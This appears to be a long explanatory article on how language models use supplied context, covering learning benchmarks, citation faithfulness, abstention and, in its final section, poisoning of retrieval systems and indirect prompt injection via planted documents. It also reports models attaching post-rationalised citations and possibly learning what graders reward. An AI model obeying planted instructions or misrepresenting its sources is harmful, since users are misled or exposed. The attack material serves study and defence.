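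In practice, though, failures are correlated, because a model that misunderstands a rule gets everything that depends on the rule wrong. Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)* lists a system built on GPT-5 mini that solved 14% of tasks and met 54.5% of the criteria. If every task counts equally in the second figure, its answers to the tasks it failed met about 47% of the criteria on average, so it is very unlikely that most of them were near misses.

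Some failures are near misses. Given measurements of an electron's path through a magnetic field, GPT-5.2 calculated the right angle of entry. Its answer failed because it didn't explain the field direction it had assumed or state the units of the position data. It is debatable whether that should count as failing to learn from the context.

The strict rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly rejected one satisfied criterion in a hundred would fail about 15% of perfect answers. Dou and colleagues had people check 100 of GPT-5.1's gradings and found over 90% accurate, so an effect of that size is possible. They also had no human baseline. Experts who wrote the material can't serve as test subjects, and other people might lack the background to follow it. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models with each other than for measuring how far they are from a competent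 employee with the same manual.

The models in the table are about a year old. LLM Stats lists a developer-reported score of 20.5% for MiniMax M3 in June 2026, which would have put that model third. Two related tests suggest that models also struggle with everyday material and with images. *CL-bench Life* (2026) uses everyday messages, scattered notes and activity records. Giving models more attempts soon stopped producing new solutions, and few tasks were solved on every attempt. On *CLBench-V*, where the context includes images, the best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1.

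### Writing the rules down first

A person who has to apply a long manual often makes a short guide to it first. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Context to Skills*, had models do the same. Their method, Ctx2Skill, produces "skills", which are rules and procedures in plain language that go into the prompt along with the original context. For the leave policy, a skill might be "First find the full-time entitlement, then subtract what the partner has taken, then reduce for part-time hours." The method runs in rounds:

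1. One copy of the model, the Challenger, reads the context and writes practice tasks with criteria.
2. Another copy, the Reasoner, attempts them using the context and the current skills.
3. A third copy, the Judge, marks every criterion and fails any answer that misses one.
4. Further calls to the model examine the failed tasks, work out what the skills lack and rewrite them. They also use the solved tasks to teach the Challenger to write harder ones.

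After several rounds, the practice tasks can become so extreme that the skills are of little use on other tasks. The software therefore saves each round's skills, along with the hardest task failed and the easiest task solved, and tests every version of the skills on all the saved tasks. It multiplies each version's success rates on the hard and easy tasks and picks the version with the highest product. To keep either rate from being zero, it adds 1 to both the number solved and the total. With five hard and five easy tasks, a version that solves four hard and two easy ones scores 5/6 × 3/6 = 0.42. The software would instead pick a version that solves two hard and all five easy ones, which scores 3/6 × 6/6 = 0.50.

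*ContextGuard* (2026) takes a simpler approach, in which the model checks its own answer against the context. The table gives the share of CL-bench tasks solved. The ContextGuard results come from Wizwand's *Context Learning Task-Solving on CL-Bench*.

| Method | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctx2Skill | GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 16.5% |
| Ctx2Skill | GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 25.8% |
| Ctx2Skill | GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 21.4% |
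| ContextGuard | Qwen3.5 9B | 10.4% | 15.8% |

The gain for GPT-5.1 looks smaller, at 2.1 points, when Ctx2Skill is compared with the 23.7% that Dou and colleagues measured for the same model at its highest reasoning setting. The method also has no outside check, so if the model misreads a rule, the same misreading can enter the practice tasks, the criteria and the skills. Misapplied material was the most common fault in the better models' answers.

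*Ask Before You Answer* (2026) reports that the best result with GPT-5.1 is 28.1%. That result comes from the method in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), in which the model lists the requirements for the answer, writes the answer, looks for flaws in it and fixes them. The model also gets example criteria in the style of the benchmark, which may raise its score by teaching it what graders look for without improving its understanding of the material.

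Ctx2Skill is expensive. *Ask Before You Answer* reports that it uses 2.4 to 3.1 million tokens per task on CL-bench Life, almost all of them for practice. At GPT-6 Astra's input rate, that would cost $24 to $31 per task, and output tokens cost more. Nearly every task in that benchmark has its own context, so the skills learned from practice are usually used only once. A company with thousands of questions about one leave policy would need to write the skills once and could reuse them until the policy changed.

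### Memory from one task to the next

Agents that work on a project for weeks learn things that no manual contains, such as which test always fails or which supplier sends invoices twice. The model loses this information when the context ends, so developers add memory systems that save information outside the context and put parts of it back later. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) describes several. MemGPT moves information in and out of the context much the way an operating system manages a computer's memory. Reflexion stores the model's criticisms of its own attempts, and Voyager stores skills as program code.

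Xu, Dai and Zhang compare such a store to a diary, which helps only someone who thinks to consult it. They back this up with a theorem. Suppose a field has k concepts, and the model must learn how every pair of them combines. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. If the store holds examples of n pairs, and the model is right about the others with a probability of at most u, its accuracy is at most

n/N + (1 − n/N) × u

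With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If u, the accuracy on pairs that aren't stored, is 60%, reaching 90% accuracy overall takes about 3,700 stored examples. A learner that changes its weights may need far fewer because it can learn the rule behind the pairs. The number then depends on how complex the rule is.

The difference depends on u. Xu, Dai and Zhang acknowledge that if the model can infer the rule from the examples in its context, u may reach 90% and the difference disappears. The theorem also assumes a learner well suited to the rule, which ordinary fine-tuning of a language model may not be. They did not test the comparison on leading models with equal computation. Results on CL-bench suggest that u is often low for unfamiliar rules, but measuring how low requires experiments on each kind of task.

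*Continual Learning Bench*, from researchers at Berkeley, Wisconsin and Snorkel AI, tests whether agents improve over a series of related tasks. It is also abbreviated to CL-Bench but is unrelated to the benchmark of Dou and colleagues. It has 301 tasks in six series. In one series, the agent plays poker against an opponent with a fixed weakness. In another, it answers questions about an unfamiliar database whose structure changes along the way. Each system does the tasks both with its memory kept and with its memory wiped after each task, and its gain is the difference between the two results.

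The table gives GPT-5.4's results from Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*. A reward of 0 means no better than a fixed reference system without memory, and 1 is a reference ceiling.

| System | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tasks simply left in the context | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18.39 |
| Mem0, a store of extracted facts | 0.148 | 0.224 | $18.34 |
| A notepad the model edits | 0.104 | 0.156 | $14.28 |
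| ACE, a regularly revised set of lessons | 0.066 | 0.077 | $62.75 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 0.057 | 0.120 | $27.21 |

Leaving everything in the context gave the best final results, and the benchmark's developers conclude that dedicated memory systems don't solve the problem. Mem0 had a larger gain than the plain context but still finished lower, so it must have started from a weaker position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a plain context earned the highest reward, which was only 0.196. Agents often drew too much from their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned.

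The plain context probably did well because it keeps the whole history, whereas a memory system has to select what to save before the later tasks are known. But this works only while the history fits in the context window.

### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a longer experiment, EBR-bench, with *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based game. A model plays the same opening part of the game repeatedly, with access to the rules and its own notes, and can achieve up to 21 objectives per game. An experienced human achieved 20. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved far fewer and did not improve over 30 games.

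Their play shows some of the reasons. "Fatigue" removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets 15 rounds out of a day, while random play takes 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, which left them fewer than eight rounds, and they didn't get better at avoiding fatigue. Most of their games didn't count towards the score so that they could try different decks, but they tried few of the possible ones and so had little evidence about which was best.

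Epoch AI then gave the models all the advice an experienced player could think of, but they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. So weak notes were only part of the problem, and the models also struggled to apply good ones. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. Similarly, Aycock and colleagues found that models working with Kalamang gained more from concrete examples than from general explanations.

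*EdgeBench* (2026), which ByteDance published the same month, appears to contradict the flat scores. Its fitted curve for Opus 4.8 on 134 practical tasks rises from about 30 points after one hour to about 51 after twelve. But the agent could also score higher because it had more time to work, not because it learned. A comparison with an agent whose memory is wiped regularly, as in Continual Learning Bench, would show how much of the gain comes from learning.

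Models' gains from practice on EBR-bench increased between July and October. Epoch AI now measures learning by comparing a model's best score in the last two of ten games with its best score when it plays only two. In July the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives after practice in one setting, and other leading models two or three more. Epoch AI found that more capable models took better notes. An outside audit in July had found notes full of irrelevant anecdotes and uncorrected contradictions, and had suggested making the models reorganise them regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers good note-taking part of the ability it wants to measure.

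The amount of history a model keeps also affects its score, and keeping more is not always better, even when the context has room for it. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the software summarised its history at 250,000 tokens than when it let the context nearly fill up. The same change lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 points.

Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a profile of one of the researchers, reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts at the game by using a single very powerful card that bypasses much of the strategy. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wants to measure whether models master the whole game. That is reasonable, but finding such a shortcut is also a kind of learning. Earlier models had played the same card without discovering how to exploit it, and the best human in the study used it too. Even without the card, leading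 models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar change on a set of unfamiliar games. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally completes a level in about as many actions as a person does. Understanding the game is still the harder part, and on EBR-bench it depends on what the model tries and what it writes down.

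## Whether answers are supported by their sources, and whether models say when sources fall short

A model can misread a policy and still link to it, which makes the answer look checked. An answer with a citation can have several problems. It may be false. It may be unfaithful, meaning that nothing in the supplied text supports it. The citation may point to the wrong passage when another one supports the sentence. Or the cited passage may support the sentence, but the model answered from parametric knowledge without using it.

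Suppose a search returns the old leave policy (16 weeks), the new one (20 weeks) and an FAQ that explains how to apply for leave but gives no figure.

| Answer and citation | Where the model got the figure | True? | Does any supplied text support it? | Does the cited passage support it? | Did the model use the cited passage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks, citing the new policy | New policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
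| 20 weeks, citing the FAQ | New policy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 16 weeks, citing the old policy | Old policy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 16 weeks, citing the old policy | Training | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The employee sees the same text in both cases where the answer is 16 weeks. Opening the link would confirm the figure, even though the figure is wrong.

### Citation precision and recall

Two common measures, citation precision and citation recall, cover only the link between a sentence and its citation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes precision as the average correctness of the citations and recall as the share of all statements that have an accurate citation.

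Suppose an answer has five statements. The first has two citations that support it, the second and third have one supporting citation each, the fourth has one citation that doesn't support it, and the fifth has none. Four of the five citations support their statements, so precision is 80%. Three of the five statements have supporting citations, so recall is 60%.

Both numbers can be high even when the citations are useless. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asks how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The model answers that in the novel *The Choice* she is in a coma for three months. It attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "The Choice", which the user already knew or didn't ask about, and none to "three months". Precision is still 100% if the five citations are accurate.

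### Whether the model used the passage it cites

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document was in the model's context, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. This is stricter than the usual definition, which requires only that the document support the statement. They call a citation post-rationalised if the model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees with the answer. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany might cite a page about Berlin's nightlife just because the page contains the word "Berlin".

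They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained for RAG, on questions from Natural Questions with five passages each:

1. The model answered each question with citations.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document, where it had no context.
3. The model answered again with the altered document in its prompt.
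4. If the model made the same statement again, as it did in 63–70% of cases, they checked whether it now cited the altered document for it.

It did so 12% of the time when the altered document was a random one, 57% when it was one the model had rated relevant but never cited, and 55% when it was one the model had cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, which overstates the result. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that received a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalised. The passage the model had originally cited was normally still in the prompt, so the model could have used that passage and added a second, worthless citation. The test does show that Command R+ often attaches citations by matching words. Cohere's recommended prompt may encourage this, since it has the model write the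 answer first without citations and then again with them. The experiment covers one model from 2024, and Wallat and colleagues acknowledge its limits.

A more direct test is to change the fact in the document and see if the answer changes. *PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) leaves a blank in each document where the answer belongs and fills it with several different values in turn, usually three. A model that ignored the documents could be right for at most one of the values. GPT-4o scored about 67%, and rewriting the documents in other styles hardly changed its score. This method can't settle every case. If two documents both give 20 weeks and someone changes one of them to 22, a model may still answer 20 even though it used both.

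Even when a cited passage supports the sentence, it can matter whether the model used that passage to write it. It matters little to a reader who opens every source, but Wallat and colleagues are thinking of law and medicine, where documents are complex and a quick check may not reveal a misreading. Also, a model that answers first and looks for support afterwards will tend to find the document that agrees with its memory, which in the leave example is the old policy.

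### Legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial legal RAG products, two from Thomson Reuters and one from LexisNexis, which had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before running them, so that they couldn't pick questions the tools were known to fail. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand.

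An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but only because Ask Practical Law AI so rarely gave a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, its rate was about 45%, compared with 44% for Westlaw's tool and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were also longer than Lexis+ AI's, averaging 350 words compared with 219, and a longer answer has more statements that could be false.

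Most of the examples of errors that Magesh and colleagues published involve real sources. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court decided. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI produced a real case by another judge. LexisNexis's claim was true in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors can be more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer can discover an invented case by looking it up but has to read *Robers* to discover that the tool misstated it.

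Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations in a second pass and leaves out any case marked as no longer good law. If so, users can't trace the statements that are most likely to be false.

For comparison, GPT-4 without documents hallucinated in 43% of its answers, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The difference is a poor measure of the effect of retrieval. Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably raised its error rate, and the legal products differ from GPT-4 in more than their access to documents.

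These results are also old. Magesh and colleagues tested the LexisNexis and Practical Law tools in March and April 2024 and the Westlaw tool in May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution for this reason. The kinds of error have probably changed less than the percentages. The law students who used Vincent AI handed in work with few hallucinations, but they could correct its answers first.

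### Answers about the news

About 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey use AI chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The largest test of such answers comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports that journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They checked accuracy, sourcing, context and whether each answer separated opinion from fact.

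They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had invented or outdated details. Those figures add up to 51%, six points more than 45%, so at least 6% of the answers had both. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

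An answer with every fact right could still count towards the 45% if it left out its source or necessary context, so the figure is not a hallucination rate. The graders worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were using, which gives them expertise but also a stake in the result.

The study, published in October 2025, was the second round of research that the BBC had begun on its own, with the first round published that February. Where the two rounds are comparable, the EBU and BBC found that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, a large improvement within a year. In this comparison, about half of Gemini's answers had a significant issue, against a third for the other assistants. The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television was still giving the October 2025 figures in July 2026. All four assistants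 now have newer models.

In a smaller, more recent British test, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded their answers to 22 of them by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many accurate answers, and none that repeated the main false claim behind the sensitive civic questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, and they were inconsistent about attributing claims to sources. An old benefit rate with a link to an official page is another case of the parental-leave problem, because the source supports an answer that is out of date.

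### How automatic judges score support

Hand grading is slow, so most tests use software to score answers. The software typically splits an answer into statements, compares each one with the cited or supplied passage, and reports the share of statements that the passage supports. The comparison may use an entailment model, which is trained to predict whether one text follows from another, or a general language model given written criteria.

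Splitting the answer can cause errors even before the judge looks for support. The model that Wallat and colleagues tested attached one citation to the single word "tallest" in the sentence "The Emperor Penguin is the tallest or biggest penguin in the world". To check that citation, the judge first has to work out that the claim compares emperor penguins with all other penguins.

The simplest way to check an answer is to search it for the reference answer, but this rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that this method rejected "August 13, 1896" because the reference was "13 August 1896", and "Jerry Buss" because it was "Gerald Hatten Buss". It accepted an answer that contained the words "Rings of Power" but discussed the plot of a series and didn't say which premiere was the most watched. On one set of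 questions where the documents were sufficient, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% by this method and 74% when a language model judged the answers. Exact matching still catches some omissions that a lenient judge could miss. Tan and colleagues saw GPT-4 models shorten a full date to the month and year even though the document gave the day.

A judge's small error rates matter most when the models it judges rarely make unsupported statements. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsupported statements but also wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. If 4% of a model's statements are unsupported, the judge reports 0.9 × 4% + 0.05 × 96%, or 8.4%. For a model with 2% unsupported statements, it reports 6.7%. The true error rate has halved, but the reported one has fallen by only a fifth, and most of the statements the judge flags for the second model are actually supported. A ranking of leading models by such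 a score may therefore depend more on how well each model's writing style suits the judge than on how often its statements are unsupported.

Human grading is imperfect too. When a fourth person regraded 48 of the legal answers using only the written criteria, the new grades matched the original ones 85.4% of the time. Magesh and colleagues still rejected automatic grading because they thought adherence to legal authority was so important in legal research that people had to check it by hand.

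A human or automatic judge checking whether the source supports the answer would accept "16 weeks" with a citation to the old policy, unless it also checked whether the policy was still in force.

### Sufficient context

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, the retrieved passages may not have contained enough information. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. Judging this doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can do it before it replies. The test differs from entailment, which checks whether the text implies a particular answer.

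Their examples show how strict the definition is. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country he lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. A contradictory context is insufficient unless it also gives a way to resolve the contradiction, so the two leave policies together are insufficient if neither has a date and sufficient if both do. The old policy on its own is sufficient, because the definition deliberately allows the answer in the text to be wrong.

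To automate the judgement, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition of sufficient context and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, compared with 83% for an entailment model and 81% for a check of whether the reference answer appeared in the text. The entailment model was usually right when it classified a context as sufficient, but it missed more than a quarter of the sufficient contexts.

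They then applied the Gemini judge to three standard sets of questions. The context was sufficient for 77.4% of the questions in FreshQA, which comes with hand-picked web pages, but for about 45% in MuSiQue, whose questions combine two to four facts, and about 44% in HotpotQA. MuSiQue's low figure is surprising because the dataset includes passages that are supposed to make every question answerable. The HotpotQA figure depends partly on the search, which the researchers did not try to optimise. A model's mediocre score on these tests may therefore reflect missing information rather than poor use of the context.

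### Answering when the text is not enough

The ideal model answers correctly when it can and otherwise abstains (declines to answer). The table shows how five models did on the 115 questions with human labels, 63 with sufficient context and 52 without.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: declined | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
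| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 17.5% | 4.8% | 7.7% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

All five models did much better with sufficient context, but four of them still answered wrongly at least one time in eight. With insufficient context, they declined more often than they answered wrongly. On Joren and colleagues' larger question sets, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined, especially when a question required combining facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, almost never answered wrongly when the context was sufficient, but did so on more than a third of the questions when it wasn't. These models are from 2024. Each question in the right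 half of the table is worth about 2 points.

Supplying documents also made models less likely to decline to answer. Joren and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6% and GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. They suspect that any added text makes a model more confident. Some of the drop is desirable, since many of the documents did contain the answer. To separate the two effects, one would compare the same questions with no text and with insufficient text, and count how many refusals became wrong answers. Retrieval has made things worse if the assistant would have told the employee to ask the personnel department but instead takes a figure from a page about holiday leave.

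Models also sometimes answered correctly when the text was insufficient. On the larger question sets, the leading models were right in 35–62% of the cases that the Gemini judge had classified as insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the model supplied a missing fact from its weights. For example, one question asked which role an actress played in a television series, and the documents named the actress but not the role. In some cases, the judge had made a mistake.

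Those answers are true, but the supplied text doesn't support them, so whether they are successes depends on which of the four questions a user cares about. A quiz player would be happy with them, but under the legal study's definition, a correct answer is a hallucination if the model cites a source that doesn't support it.

### Deciding when to decline

A model that declined to answer whenever its context was insufficient would withhold many correct answers. On MuSiQue, 55.4% of contexts were insufficient, and GPT-4o still answered correctly in 61.4% of those cases, so this rule would have withheld correct answers to about 34% of all questions.

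Joren and colleagues instead combined a judgement of whether the context was sufficient with the answering model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. They used a smaller model for the judgement to save computation. To get the estimate, they asked the commercial models for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. For the open models, they sampled 20 answers per question and had the model repeatedly rate whether they were correct. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turned the judgement and the estimate into a single score, and the system declined to answer when the score was below a chosen threshold.

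Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and should raise accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 questions. If the system declines 30, of which the model would have got 22 wrong and 8 right, it gets 52 of the remaining 70 right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 74%, but the system withholds 8 correct answers.

On HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency signal improved accuracy by more than 10 points for Gemma 2 27B at the strictest settings, and by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the signal had a weight of zero in the regression and did not improve accuracy. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, so its own confidence ratings already identified most of the errors that the method could find.

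How confident a system should be before it answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above c/(1 + c). If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, that threshold is 75%. A benchmark that counts only correct answers sets c to zero, so guessing never lowers a model's score.

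Training the model itself to decline worked badly. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions. For 400 questions with insufficient context, they replaced the original answer with "I don't know". Before the training, the model declined 11.8% of test questions and answered 59.4% wrongly; afterwards, it declined 2.2% and answered 74.8% wrongly. Fine-tuning on the original answers alone had eliminated refusals, so the 400 examples had some effect, but far too little to offset the other 1,600. The training runs were unstable, and a larger model or a different mixture of examples might do better.

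An instruction to decline when the documents don't contain the answer is easier to add, and many RAG tests include one. Tan and colleagues point out that this instruction distorts comparisons between models, because those that are better at following instructions also refuse more. A model can score lower because it followed the instruction, even if it reads the documents as well as the others, so it is important to report wrong answers and refusals separately, as in the table above.

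An agent can also search again when the text is insufficient. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a commercial system that keeps searching until it has sufficient context. If a user asks for the specifications of the server used in a project, a single search might find only the server's ID number, but the agent can use that number to search a second database. Such a system should decline less often without guessing more. However, its stopping rule, like the definition of sufficient context behind it, doesn't test whether the text is correct. If a search returned only the old leave policy, the agent would have sufficient context, so it would stop and answer "16 weeks".

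## Documents planted to mislead the model

An outdated policy misleads a model by accident, but people can also write documents to mislead it on purpose. They can do this without access to the model, by editing a file in the collection, publishing a web page that the search may return, or sending an email that an assistant will read.

Supplied text is a security problem because the software joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages into one sequence of tokens, and the model applies the same attention formula to all of them. Chat software marks where each part begins, and training teaches models to give instructions from developers and users priority over text in documents. But this priority is only a learned tendency, and nothing in the formula prevents the model from following an instruction in a retrieved file.

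Suppose an outsider gets a file into the company's document store. The file might be a forged policy that gives 26 weeks of leave, in which case the attack succeeds if the search returns the file and the model repeats the figure. Or it might contain an instruction to ask employees for their bank details, in which case the attack succeeds if the model follows the instruction. Security researchers call the second attack indirect prompt injection, because the instruction comes from a document instead of the user. A forged policy mainly affects answers about leave, but a hidden instruction can be unrelated to the question, and can trigger actions if the assistant can send emails or change files.

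### A few passages among millions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how little false text it takes to control a RAG system's answer. They selected 100 questions, chose a wrong answer for each, and added five false passages per question (about 0.0002% of the collection) to 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. In the main version of the attack, they used no information about the other passages, the retriever or the generator. With either PaLM 2 or GPT-4 as the generator, the system gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time. Without the false passages, the PaLM 2 system had answered 70% of the questions correctly.

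To work, a planted passage has to rank highly for the question and lead the model to the wrong answer. Passages that contained the false claim but no text to improve their ranking succeeded only 69% of the time, because the search returned about half of them. Text designed only to rank highly almost never worked.

The generator received only five passages per question, and about 96% of them were planted, so the 0.0002% is less remarkable than it sounds. When the system retrieved more than five, the extra passages were genuine and the attack succeeded less often. The automatic scoring slightly overstated the attack's success. When people checked GPT-4's answers by hand, the success rate was 92%. The generators date from 2023 or earlier.

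### When the model may use nothing else

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, studied what happens when someone alters passages after the search has found them, for example by breaking into the software that passes them to the model. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 37 questions about well-known facts, with three passages for each. A program swapped names, changed numbers or inserted negations in up to three of them. It often found nothing suitable to change, so Fasolino sorted the results by how many passages it had actually altered. (A programming error in an earlier version of the study had put an altered passage into the supposedly clean baseline.)

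| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers containing a planted falsehood | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

Fasolino's "fooled rate" is the share of correct answers lost, including cases where the model declined to answer. With all three passages altered, the attack made the model decline far more often than repeat a falsehood. Declining doesn't show that the model detected the tampering, since more than half of the answers that contained a planted falsehood also said that the information was insufficient. The model repeated swapped names and numbers in 15.2% of cases but repeated inserted negations in only about 1%.

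The rows are not fully comparable, because some questions had passages with more to alter. With clean passages, the model declined 31.3% of the time in the first row but 12.2% of the time across all the questions. The last row covers only 105 runs, and its 72.0% has a confidence interval from 51.5% to 92.0%. The damage clearly grows with the number of altered passages, but the exact rates are uncertain.

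Fasolino also tested the model without tampering. It answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without passages and 77.6% with clean retrieved passages. When it received three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but replied "Not enough information" when given the retrieved passages.

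The model behaved this way because the prompt restricted it to the context and required the reply "Not enough information" if the context fell short. A model that follows this instruction can't fall back on its parametric knowledge when the search misses, even if that knowledge includes the answer. It also can't use that knowledge to reject a false passage, so an instruction meant to keep answers faithful also removes a defence against tampering.

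Fasolino acknowledges that the closed-book prompt had to be different, because a model with no context can't answer only from the context. It asked the model to answer from its own knowledge, and the model never declined. The six-point difference is nine answers out of 147, and some of it may come from the change of instructions. Giving the model the passages and letting it also use its own knowledge would separate the effect of the passages from that of the instructions. The questions also concerned famous people and places. Closed-book accuracy on a company's internal rules would be close to zero, so telling the model to answer only from the context would lose far fewer correct answers there.

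### False health advice

Crude edits can leave contradictions in a passage, which may be one reason Fasolino's model declined so often. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) used complete documents instead, with 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments. The table shows how often the models' answers agreed with the medical evidence when the user asked a neutral question and the prompt contained at most one document.

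| Document in the prompt | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Accurate web page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful web page | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| False page by a language model | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

The last row shows the most effective of six kinds of generated documents, which a language model wrote from scratch to support the wrong answer. Rewording existing misinformation was much less effective. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that false claims about COVID-19 misled the models less because developers had focused more on that subject in training. This is plausible, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

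Accurate documents helped even when false ones were present. When the user's wording leaned towards the right answer, adding an accurate document to the worst kind of false one raised GPT-4.1's score on general health questions from 1.7% to between 39% and 45%, depending on their order. With eight accurate documents and two false ones, it answered all the neutrally worded general health questions correctly. With two accurate documents and eight of the worst kind of false ones, it scored about 4%, even when the user's wording leaned towards the right answer.

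In another test, an ordinary ranking model chose the ten passages, and on average more than nine of them were planted. GPT-4.1 then got only 13% of the neutral general health questions right. But the collection held six planted documents for every accurate one, so more than three quarters of it was planted before the ranking began. The test shows the effect of flooding a subject with false documents, which is a much larger operation than adding five passages to millions.

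### Companies that want to be cited

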